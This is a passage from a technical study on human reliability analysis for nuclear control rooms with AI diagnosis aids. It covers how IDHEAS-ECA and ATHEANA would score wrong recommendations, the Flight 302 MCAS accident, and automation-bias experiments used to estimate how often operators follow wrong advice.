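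## Whether a wrong recommendation is the same hazard as a wrong display

The evidence behind the 0.3 value for misleading information comes partly from pilots using a faulty decision aid, but mostly from people misled in other ways. An analyst who applies the value to a diagnosis aid assumes that wrong advice misleads a crew about as often as a false gauge does. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the displays show at the time and whether the crew looks at them.

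This section concerns plausible wrong recommendations, meaning wrong advice from a diagnosis aid that a trained crew would not immediately reject. Operators would probably ignore an aid that told them to open a relief valve during a leak. Wrong advice to cut injection while the pressurizer level is rising would be far more dangerous because it is plausible.

### Three situations at the imaginary plant

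Suppose the imaginary plant installs a diagnosis aid. The relief valve sticks open, as before, and the pressurizer level rises. The aid's panel displays a diagnosis of overfilling and a recommendation to throttle the injection pumps. This could happen in three ways.

In a shared false reading, the aid and the valve light use the same signal, the command sent to the valve. The valve is open, but the light shows it closed, and the aid wrongly diagnoses overfilling, partly because its input also indicates that the valve is closed.

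In the contradicted-advice case, the plant has replaced the light with one that shows the valve's real position. The light shows the valve open, but the aid still gets the diagnosis wrong. Its developers trained it on simulator runs in which every leak was a pipe break, so it has no example of a leak with a rising level. The crew sees that the light and the panel conflict.

In the unchecked-advice case, the equipment is the same and the light is still correct, but the crew reads the aid's panel and throttles the pumps without looking at anything else.

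### Scoring the three situations in IDHEAS-ECA

An analyst would score the information in these situations as follows.

| Situation | Attribute selected | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared false reading | Key information is misleading | 0.3 |
| Contradicted advice | Conflicts in key information | 0.05 |
| Contradicted advice, alternative | Conflicting information, cues or symptoms | 0.1 |
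| Unchecked advice | Key information is misleading | 0.3 |

Contradicted advice has two possible scores because the NRC lists conflicting information under two factors. The score is 0.05 under reliability of information and 0.1 under task complexity, though the 0.1 applies only to understanding. Selecting both for understanding gives 0.145, but this counts one disagreement twice. Bye, Julius and Boring (2022), in *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs*, consider it extremely hard to define factors that never overlap, and leave it to the analyst to count each influence once and document the choice.

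The error probability is therefore three to six times higher if the displays share the aid's mistake, or if nobody looks at them, than if the crew sees the conflict. Even the 0.1 may be too low for this plant, because the rising level seems to support the aid and the light contradicts both. Crews at Three Mile Island and Oconee also explained away readings that contradicted their diagnosis.

The 0.3 for unchecked advice is less secure than it appears in the table. It depends on treating the aid's output as the crew's key information. The At-Power panel's 32 percent, for crews that do not look beyond a wrong main source, supports this. But an analyst could argue that the key information was reliable, since the light was correct and in plain view, and that the crew simply failed to gather it. That would be a failure of detection, to which the information factor does not apply. With no other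 attribute selected, the probability would be 0.0001, which is implausibly low for a crew that has stopped looking. If the analyst judges that no alarm or instruction prompts the crew to check the light, so that someone has to search for it, the value for detection is 0.05. The same behaviour can score anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.3, depending on which mental function the analyst thinks has failed.

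Nobody knows before an accident whether a crew will check the advice, so the analyst also needs the share of crews that would. If 70 percent of crews compared the advice with the displays, the estimate, using 0.1 for those crews and 0.3 for the rest, would be

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16

If only 20 percent did so, it would be 0.26. These shares are invented. Experiments on how often people follow wrong advice are the best guide to the real ones.

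One further attribute applies when a system is too complex for operators to predict its behaviour, and another when they cannot tell how it might fail. Each has a weight of 2 for understanding, and many machine-learning aids would qualify for both. Together they would triple the probability, from 0.1 to 0.3 for contradicted advice and from 0.3 to 0.9 for unchecked advice. But the worksheet's ready-made wording for control-room actions also rules out both attributes, because training should make the instruments and controls transparent to operators. An analyst who accepts that wording for a machine-learning aid would leave out one of the main ways the aid differs from a gauge.

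### How ATHEANA would describe them

An ATHEANA team would start with the unsafe action, throttling the pumps, and ask what would make it look right to the crew. The aid would be part of the error-forcing context in all three situations but would contribute to it differently in each.

Tracing dependencies would reveal the common signal behind the shared false reading, just as it revealed the false light. The team could not then count the aid as a separate chance to catch the error. The aid might make the error more likely, because a crew that sees two sources agree has more reason to trust its first explanation. IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.3 for the false light whether or not the plant has an aid, but ATHEANA's experts could give a higher figure when the aid repeats the mistake.

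For contradicted advice, the team would have to look for accidents that could cause the aid to give wrong advice, as well as accidents that mislead people. *ATHEANA*, a page in a collection of online notes on AI advice in nuclear plants, suggests asking which plant conditions could lead to wrong advice, how that advice would fit what operators expect, and why they would follow it instead of noticing the error. These questions fit the existing searches well, although the page does not work through an example. At the imaginary plant, the correct light would help the crew, so the team would look for complicating factors that might lead the crew to dismiss it. A history of faults in the light would give the crew a reason to believe the aid instead. At Seabrook, operators who had to choose between two gauges chose the wrong one.

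When a crew acts on advice without checking it, the context consists mainly of human factors. The team would ask the instructor whether crews still make their own diagnosis after the aid gives one, and would record the answer with the other informal rules. If crews normally act on the advice at once, that part of the context is always present. The frequency of the dangerous situation then depends almost entirely on how often the aid gives wrong but plausible advice in this kind of accident.

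### What an aid does that a gauge does not

A gauge shows one quantity, which the crew has to interpret, while a diagnosis aid also provides the conclusion. Operators building their own explanation can notice a reading that does not fit, but those given a finished diagnosis have to redo much of that work to test it. Zhang (2025), in a doctoral thesis on AI decision support, argues that people often cannot work effectively with complete recommendations, particularly wrong ones, because they had no part in producing them.

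An aid can also give reasons for its advice, which may help or harm. Bye doubts that anyone can fully explain how an AI system works internally, but thinks it may be possible to show operators the reasons for its conclusions. Suppose a relief valve is open, but the aid's panel lists "relief valve closed" among its reasons. A crew with a correct valve light could see that this was false, but if the light and the aid shared the same false reading, the listed reason would seem to confirm the light.

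According to *ATHEANA*, language models may also produce fluent but entirely made-up reasoning and reinforce an operator's wrong first impression. If a crew asks one whether the pressurizer is overfilling, it may repeat the crew's own guess and add an argument for it, whereas a faulty gauge can agree with the crew only by coincidence.

Trust distinguishes wrong recommendations from wrong displays less clearly, because operators learn to rely on both gauges and aids when they are usually right. Bye stresses that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. Stein, in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that even highly accurate systems lead experts to check less, consider fewer explanations and miss more errors when the automation fails. Stein writes about AI in safety and regulatory work, but a control-room crew in an emergency usually has less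 time to check than an engineer writing an assessment.

High accuracy also means operators rarely see the aid make a mistake. If an aid is wrong once in 100 uses and an operator uses it 50 times a year, the operator has a 61 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of seeing no errors that year. Instructors could add wrong advice to simulator exercises, much as some exercises already include misleading instruments. Bye suggests giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay active, though he admits the idea may be too wild.

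The most important difference may be when the two fail. A pressure gauge usually works equally well in familiar and unfamiliar accidents, but a machine-learning aid is more likely to be wrong when an accident differs from those in its training data. Crews often train on simulators with accidents similar to those in that data, so the aid may be wrong just when operators are least able to correct it. The contradicted advice at the imaginary plant is an example, since a leak with a rising level was new to both the crew and the aid.

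But an aid can also be wrong on cases that people find easy. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes research in which an algorithm performed poorly on cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When the nurses saw its misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. An ATHEANA team could miss such errors because it searches for versions of an accident that are difficult for people. A plant with an aid would also need to examine ordinary pipe breaks, which crews normally recognise.

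### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019 shows how one faulty sensor can affect both a display and an automatic system. Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* reconstructs the crash from the accident reports. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

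Shortly after take-off the left sensor, the only one MCAS used, failed and gave values as high as 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor never exceeded 15.3. The false signal set off a stall warning on the captain's side and corrupted the captain's display, which then disagreed with the first officer's. An alert for disagreement between the sensors was available as an option, but the airline had not bought it.

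MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the captain countered it with the electric trim, which adjusts the aircraft's tail. The first officer then suggested cutting power to the trim system. The captain agreed, and when MCAS activated a third time it had no effect. But the engines were still at high thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored power, MCAS activated a fourth time, and the aircraft went into a dive they could not recover from. Their limited training on the 737 MAX had not covered MCAS.

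This accident does not fit neatly into any of the three situations. For the captain, it resembled a shared false reading, because the bad sensor fed both the captain's display and MCAS. For the two pilots together, it was a conflict, because the first officer's instruments showed different readings. In IDHEAS-ECA, the score would be 0.3 if the analyst considered only the captain's information, and 0.05 or 0.1 if the first officer's instruments were included. A score of 0.3 seems more realistic for the first moments, when the pilots had no alert explaining why their displays differed.

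The crash provides little evidence about how often people follow wrong advice, because MCAS gave none. It was conventional software that moved the controls itself, and the pilots fought it. Bye (2024), in *Human Success*, points out that the algorithm worked as designed and that the fault was in its input. A diagnosis aid could also be wrong because of a false input, but the pumps would keep running until an operator turned them down. The crew would therefore have a chance to stop the error before it took effect, unlike the pilots of Flight 302.

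Jafarli and Al-Douri identify eight human failure events in the accident, which they trace to 13 failures by the crew. Nine of these were in taking action, three in making decisions and only one in gathering information. They do not analyse the failures of the sensor and MCAS in the same way, and say that future work should define failure modes for AI systems and estimate their probabilities. In 2024, Bye asked whether analysts would record an automation failure as a human failure to detect it. He worried that this would put the blame on people, and suggested identifying the automation's failures separately and then asking what chance the operators had to save the situation. This would suit a diagnosis aid too, because the analyst would have to estimate how often the aid is wrong before asking how often crews follow it.

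### The dispute over new failure modes

Specialists disagree about whether AI advice requires new categories of human failure. In his 2026 paper, Bye asks whether AI-based automation or support systems will introduce failure modes that ordinary automation does not have, and answers "Maybe not". He thinks the person's role in relation to the technology is what matters, so methods that start from the person should still work. He accepts, however, that automation itself may have created new failure modes. In their 2022 paper, Bye and colleagues argue that the cognitive failure modes in IDHEAS-ECA are the same in digital and analog control rooms. They are less confident about cyberattacks that falsify indicators, and write that human reliability analysts do not yet understand the resulting errors well.

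*Human Reliability Analysis*, another page in the online notes, takes the opposing view. It lists three new kinds of human failure event: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice, and accepting invented information as fact. *Report 5*, from the same collection, concludes that no standard method can model the interaction between operators and AI without modification. The notes are not strong evidence, since they describe all their own figures as illustrative and cite no measurements of crews using such systems.

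Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, take a middle position. They warn that complex AI systems may lead to unexpected types of error. Analysts could cover some of the effects with existing factors, such as interface quality, task complexity or training, but nobody set the values for those factors with AI in mind. Skogstad and colleagues would ideally create new task types and factors. Boring co-wrote this paper and the 2022 one, so the two positions are probably compatible.

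The case in which the light and the aid share a false reading supports Bye's view. The crew misunderstands the plant for the same reason it would without an aid, and the human failure event in the PRA is the same, too little injection during a small leak. The analyst only has to model the light and the aid as failing together.

Contradicted advice is more complicated. A human failure event is defined by what people did or failed to do, but "following incorrect advice" describes why they did it. One crew may throttle the pumps because it misreads the level and another because the aid recommended it, but both leave the reactor with too little injection, so the second crew doesn't need a separate event. However, an aid could recommend a harmful action that no crew would have considered, or recommend throttling in a pipe break where crews would normally leave the pumps alone. The PRA might then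 need events that the original analysts had good reason to leave out. These would be ordinary errors of commission, but the analysts would have to study the aid to find them.

There is less reason to add a new event for overriding correct advice. A crew that rejects good advice and throttles the pumps makes an error it could also have made without an aid. The plant loses a possible benefit, but its risk does not increase unless it relied on the aid to justify a change such as a smaller crew or less training. Counting the acceptance of invented information as a separate event would risk counting the same error twice, because an invented reading acts like a false display and an invented diagnosis is wrong advice.

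*PSA Integration*, also from the notes, makes a more useful proposal, to split the event tree by whether the advice is right and whether the operators follow it. It labels the branch in which operators reject wrong advice a success. That is too generous, because a crew that rejects the diagnosis of overfilling still has to discover the stuck valve and may have lost time. The analyst should give that branch at least the error probability of a crew without an aid.

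Unchecked advice is the hardest case for Bye's view, because it is unclear which failure mode applies. The notes class it as a failure of decisionmaking and suggest treating the AI system as a team member under the "teamwork" function of IDHEAS-ECA. But IDHEAS-ECA has no such function, only interteam coordination, which covers separate teams. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) reports the same mistake by a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, in an IDHEAS-ECA analysis of a steam generator tube rupture. Xing and Chang, two of the method's developers, reviewed the analysis and corrected "teamwork" to interteam coordination, adding that crews typically do not need it in that accident. The method does include teamwork as an influencing factor, but that factor can only multiply a base value.

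*Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) draws on research into automated vehicles and ships to offer a better way to think about unchecked advice. An automated system that detects it cannot cope can alert the operator to take over. When it does not detect the problem, the operator has to notice the danger unprompted. The error is the same in both cases, a failure to take over, but the mental task is harder in the second. Similarly, a low score on a diagnosis aid's panel might prompt a crew to check the displays, while a score of 0.92 on a wrong diagnosis would not. The existing failure modes could cover both situations, but the analyst would need different error probabilities for them.

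The published values help little with that difference. The value of 0.05 for conflicting information probably comes from the training data, in which operators were presumably comparing ordinary plant instruments. An analyst who uses it when a gauge contradicts an aid's advice is therefore assuming that a crew would resolve such a conflict as well as it resolves one between two gauges.

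## How often operators follow a wrong recommendation

IDHEAS-ECA gives no numerical value for a crew that has to choose between a gauge and a diagnosis aid, but researchers in aviation and medicine have tested how people respond to wrong automated advice. In most of these experiments they planted the errors, so they knew when the advice was wrong. They call the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it automation bias. People with this bias may overlook a problem that the system fails to flag or act on wrong advice. Experiments on acting on wrong advice can give the probability that operators act on a recommendation, given that it is wrong.

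### Pilots with a faulty icing aid

The highest error rates in the NRC's data on misleading information come from an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) summarise in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and not at all in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them how to respond. The aid was right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so the pilots had some evidence of their own.

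The stall rates in the NRC's data are 30 percent without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues report the two kinds of information separately, so the 89 percent covers only the approaches on which the aid was wrong. They do not say which of the two displays the rates describe. The exact figure, 88.89 percent, is eight in nine, which could mean 96 of 108 approaches or as few as eight of nine. With only nine approaches, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 52 to nearly 100 percent.

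Both displays helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than the unaided group. Wrong information did the most harm when it was presented as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues conclude that commands may be better when a pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display if a wrong action would be very serious or there is time to think. The crew at the imaginary plant has minutes to decide and could damage the core, so this reasoning favours an aid that displays the fault over one that recommends throttling the pumps.

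### Converting an error rate into a following probability

The 89 percent is not itself a following probability, because some of those pilots would have stalled without any advice. Suppose that a share u of people err unaided, and that wrong advice misleads a share f of those who would otherwise have been right. The error rate with wrong advice, e, is then

e = u + (1 − u) × f

and solving for f gives

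f = (e − u) ÷ (1 − u)

For the pilots, the probability of following the wrong advice is (0.889 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 = 0.84. Subtraction alone gives 0.59, the increase in the error rate caused by the wrong advice. Dividing by 0.70 turns that increase into a probability for pilots who would otherwise have avoided the stall. An analyst can combine the 0.84 with the crew's unaided error probability using the first formula. Using 0.889 instead of 0.84 would count the unaided errors twice and give a total of 0.92, which is higher than the 0.889 measured in the experiment.

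The calculation assumes that people who reject the advice do as well as people who never received it. They may do worse if weighing the advice slows them down. The calculation also treats every extra stall as a case of following the advice, although the researchers counted stalls and did not record the pilots' reasons for their actions.

Many experiments have no unaided group and compare wrong advice only with right advice. Subtracting the error rate with right advice usually makes the estimated probability of following wrong advice too high, because people who ignore the wrong advice also lose the help of right advice. For the pilots, the estimate would rise only from 0.84 to 0.86, but the overestimate grows as the aid becomes more useful.

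If people can choose whether to consult the aid, the analyst also has to divide by the share who did, so that the result describes people who saw the advice. This is the relevant group for a control room where the aid's panel is always in view.

### Showing pilots the aid's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a decision aid for in-flight icing that used a neural network, a type of machine-learning model. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates stalled significantly less often. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

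Neither group flew without an aid, so the comparison cannot give the probability that operators follow a wrong recommendation. It does suggest that a confidence score makes people more cautious about doubtful advice and helps them recover from a wrong start. Both benefits depend on the score dropping when the aid is wrong.

### Control-room experiments

Ideally, an analyst would estimate the probability that operators follow a wrong recommendation from control-room data, but the process-industry experiments mostly measure how much an aid helps. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulation of a formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, one of which had an AI decision aid. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25.

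In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) also simulated formaldehyde production, with 47 participants. Some had an aid that combined expert knowledge of the plant with a model trained by trial and error. The aid improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warn that people could come to rely on it too much. They report in one place that the aid increased participants' awareness of the plant's state and in another that it might reduce that awareness.

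Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which Hsieh and others gave 32 graduate students an aid for identifying the right procedure in an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The students made 25 percent fewer errors with it. All these comparisons are between people with and without an aid. To estimate the probability that operators follow wrong advice, an analyst would also need to know when the advice was wrong and what people did then. The best recent evidence on that comes from medicine.

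### Physicians and wrong advice from language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on this question. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, for a total of 736 cases. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any errors. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, or 12.5 percent, calculated from the paper's counts.

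Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent with the model's help. But in 48 cases the physician had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer. The probability of following a wrong recommendation is therefore 17 in 48, or 0.35, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.49. This estimate doesn't require subtracting a baseline error rate, because each physician had already answered alone.

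With the same counts, the subtraction method gives too high a result if it uses the unaided error rate for all questions. On the questions that the model got wrong, physicians working alone were wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent on all questions. With the model's wrong advice, the error rate was 66 percent. Using 48 percent in the method gives the correct 0.35, but using 29 percent gives 0.52. An aid's real errors tend to occur on cases that people also find difficult, so the unaided error rate has to come from those same cases. An analyst at the imaginary plant should therefore ask how crews without an aid handle a stuck relief valve, not small leaks in general.

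A similar figure can be derived, with more assumptions, from a trial that planted errors in AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received error-free ones. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases in the group given flawed recommendations and 90.5 percent in the error-free group.

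The 76.1 percent averages cases with wrong and right advice. If the physicians with the flawed set did as well as the others on the three sound cases, their error rate on the three flawed ones was about 38 percent:

(2 × 0.239) − 0.095 = 0.383

Subtracting the 9.5 percent error rate of the other group and dividing by 0.905 gives 0.32. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which raises the figure to about 0.45 for those who saw the advice. This estimate is probably too high, because the trial had no unaided group. If physicians without advice would have been wrong in 20 percent of cases, a hypothetical figure, the probability of following the wrong advice would be 0.33.

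*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much higher rates. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

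| People and task | Share of advice that was wrong | Errors, no advice | Errors, right advice | Errors, wrong advice | Following probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots landing with ice | 30% | 30% | 18% | 89% | 0.84 |
| Dermatology physicians, real model errors | 12.5% | 48% on the questions the model got wrong | 10% | 66% | 0.35 |
| AI-trained physicians, planted errors | 50% | Not measured | 9.5% | About 38% | About 0.45 or less |
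| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | Not measured | 20% | 80% | Up to 0.75 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | Not measured | 18% | 55% | Up to 0.45 |

Stein, who reviews evidence from several industries, cites a lower result for trainee doctors reading heart tracings. Their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent when they used a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. If the 57 percent is their unaided accuracy, the probability of following a wrong recommendation is 0.16.

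### Percentages with different denominators

Some published rates of automation bias are far below those in the table. Stein reports that clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of consultations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7 percent in an experiment with pathologists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. People switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 or 9.0 percent of cases, depending on the sample.

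Such figures may be percentages of all decisions, including the many in which the advice was right or the person was already wrong. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times. That is 2.3 percent of the 736 decisions, but 35 percent of the 48 in which a physician with the right answer received wrong advice. A PRA needs the 35 percent because it models the frequency of wrong advice separately. An analyst who multiplied the 2.3 percent by the chance that the advice is wrong would count the rarity of wrong advice twice.

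### What makes people more likely to follow

Seeing the advice first probably makes people more likely to follow it, although none of these experiments isolates the effect. The pathologists, who made their own assessment before seeing the model's, were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted it, whether right or wrong. The pilots had no chance to make their own assessment first, and they were much more likely to follow the advice. But the two groups also differed in time pressure and in almost everything else. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice from language models, cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues of AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that result averages over right and wrong advice. An aid that diagnoses a plant in seconds would normally give the first opinion,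 and the crew would then have to use later evidence to reject it if it were wrong.

Explaining AI advice doesn't reliably protect people from following it when it is wrong. Stein summarises a randomized study of clinicians across 13 US states in which accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the biased advice still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

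Apparent evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. When physicians in the dermatology experiment thought that no citation supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 2 of 25 cases (8 percent). When they thought that at least one did, they gave it up in 15 of 23 (65 percent). Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the difference is large. At the imaginary plant, the rising pressurizer level is a real reading, and it would support the wrong diagnosis of overfilling just as a well-chosen citation would.

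The radiologists' results show that expertise makes people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation but does not eliminate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that detected automation bias and four that tested for it but did not detect it. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This suggests that laboratory results from the general public are a poor guide to how licensed operators behave. But the commercial pilots in the icing experiment, who were also experts doing their own job, did worst of all.

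People also follow wrong advice more often when checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify. The back-panel display at the imaginary plant makes advice harder to check in this way.

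Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but *Stuck on Suggestions* cautions that there were too few cases to detect an effect reliably. When pathologists did follow wrong advice under time pressure, their answers may have moved further towards that advice.

A 2026 trial suggests that a warning about a particular recommendation may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average accuracy rating from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial did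 not test the two additions separately, so it is unclear which one helped. A plant using this approach would also need checking models that did not share the first model's inputs, since at the imaginary plant every model would receive the same false valve signal.

### Wrong advice is much rarer outside the laboratory

Researchers include many wrong recommendations in their experiments so that they have enough cases to analyse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on urgent medical decisions, set the simulated aid's accuracy at 75 percent to produce enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. A plant would probably never install an aid that was wrong so often.

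The rate of wrong advice strongly affects whether an aid looks harmful. With an aid that was wrong on 30 percent of approaches, the pilots' overall stall rate would be

0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.39

This stall rate is worse than the 0.30 for pilots without an aid. If the aid were wrong on 1 percent of approaches and pilots behaved as before, the rate would be 0.19. The rates with and without the aid are equal when the aid is wrong about 17 percent of the time. The overall result of a laboratory experiment is therefore of little use for predicting how a deployed aid will perform. An analyst should take from it only the probability that operators follow wrong advice, and estimate how often the advice is wrong for the plant in question.

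The following probability itself may also be higher with a more accurate aid. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator working alone is right 90 percent of the time and disagrees with the aid, and that one of them must be right. If the aid is wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the aid is the one at fault is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

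If the aid is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.08. When they disagree with the aid, an operator who reasons perfectly should trust their own judgment in the laboratory but follow the aid at the plant. Rare wrong advice can mislead even a careful operator, and experiments in which the aid is often wrong probably understate how often crews would follow wrong advice when it is rare.

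However, the 1 percent is an average over all uses. The aid may be wrong most of the time in an accident unlike anything in its training data, and an operator who knew this would discount its advice. But the crew at the imaginary plant thinks it is dealing with an ordinary transient, so it has no reason to expect the aid to be less accurate than usual.

### Which results apply to licensed crews

Licensed crews have protections that the pilots and physicians lacked. They work as a team, follow procedures that make them check the plant's vital safety functions whatever their diagnosis, and usually have minutes to correct a mistake. The benefit of teamwork is uncertain. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation failed to flag, although missing a problem is different from acting on wrong advice. The extra time matters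 more, but an analyst should credit it only once, as a chance to recover from the mistake, and not also use it to lower the probability that the crew follows the wrong recommendation.

Expertise helps crews less in unfamiliar accidents, which matter most here. Operators are experts in the leaks they practise, and the pilots in the icing study followed wrong advice most in unfamiliar conditions. Simulator training could help if it includes failures of the aid. According to Stein, exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warning them that failures are possible. In the same body of research, pilots shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. An ATHEANA team should therefore not rely on what operators say they would do with an aid's advice.

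The factors that lead people to follow wrong advice probably carry over to crews better than the rates do. Commands, apparent supporting evidence, unfamiliar conditions and advice that is hard to check should make crews more likely to follow a wrong recommendation, as they did pilots, physicians and other participants. The most relevant experiments found rates of 0.35 for physicians who had already committed to an answer and 0.84 for pilots who had to act quickly on an unreliable aid. The rate for a crew that sees the advice early but has time to think is probably between these. For a plausible wrong recommendation in an unfamiliar accident, a reasonable starting value is about 0.5, with a range of 0.2 to 0.85. If a display plainly contradicts the aid and nothing else appears to support the aid, a value near 0.1 is easier to defend, since only 2 of 25 physicians gave up a correct answer when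 they saw no support for the wrong one.

These values already average over people who checked the advice and people who did not, so they replace the earlier IDHEAS-ECA totals of 0.16 and 0.26, which weighted the two groups by invented shares. The experiments suggest both totals are too low for the stuck relief valve, where the rising level and the crew's training support the wrong advice.

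## Estimating how often a diagnosis aid is plausibly wrong

The following probability applies only when the aid is wrong, so the analyst also needs to know how often that happens. For an accident of a given form, A, the quantity is

P(plausible wrong recommendation | A) = P(aid wrong | A) × P(plausible | aid wrong, A)

Developers can measure the first factor without operators by running the aid on simulated accidents. Measuring the second requires operators, because it depends on what a trained crew would accept. In his 2026 paper, Bye asks whether analysts can study an AI system by itself or have to treat it and its users as one system. Splitting the probability is a compromise between these approaches, because only the first factor depends on the aid alone.

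The analyst must first define "wrong". An aid that diagnoses a steam line break when a feedwater line has broken is wrong, but the error matters to the PRA only if it pushes the crew towards an unsafe action. At the imaginary plant, the analyst would count any output that favours cutting injection while the reactor is losing water. The analyst also has to count accidents rather than individual outputs, since an aid may update its diagnosis every few seconds and a wrong answer that lasts ten seconds does little harm. One workable rule is to count the aid as wrong in an accident if it displays the wrong diagnosis for at least a minute while the crew is deciding what to do.

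### Accuracy on a test set

Developers usually report accuracy on simulated accidents that they kept out of training. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, simulated leaks of reactor water, steam generator tube ruptures and steam line breaks at a pressurized-water reactor. They built nine diagnosis models, each trained on two of the three accident types. All nine identified the types they had trained on with 100 percent accuracy.

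That figure rests on less evidence than it seems to. The researchers cut each simulated accident into 31 overlapping five-minute windows, so their 2,511 examples came from only 81 accidents. A model trained on leaks and tube ruptures had about 209 test windows, from at most 45 accidents. They describe splitting the windows rather than the accidents into training and test sets, so the models had probably trained on windows almost identical to the test ones.

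The simulated leaks were also all in the hot and cold legs, the main pipes between the reactor and the steam generators. None was at the top of the pressurizer, where the leak that misled the crew at Three Mile Island occurred. A model could score 100 percent on this test without ever having been given a leak of that kind.

Real signals differ from simulated ones too. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that developers clean noise and anomalies out of training data, and that artificial faults don't reproduce the variety of instruments and operating conditions in a plant. In *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, Aseeri (2026) lists sensor drift, recalibration, plant ageing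 and operators' interventions as further sources of difference.

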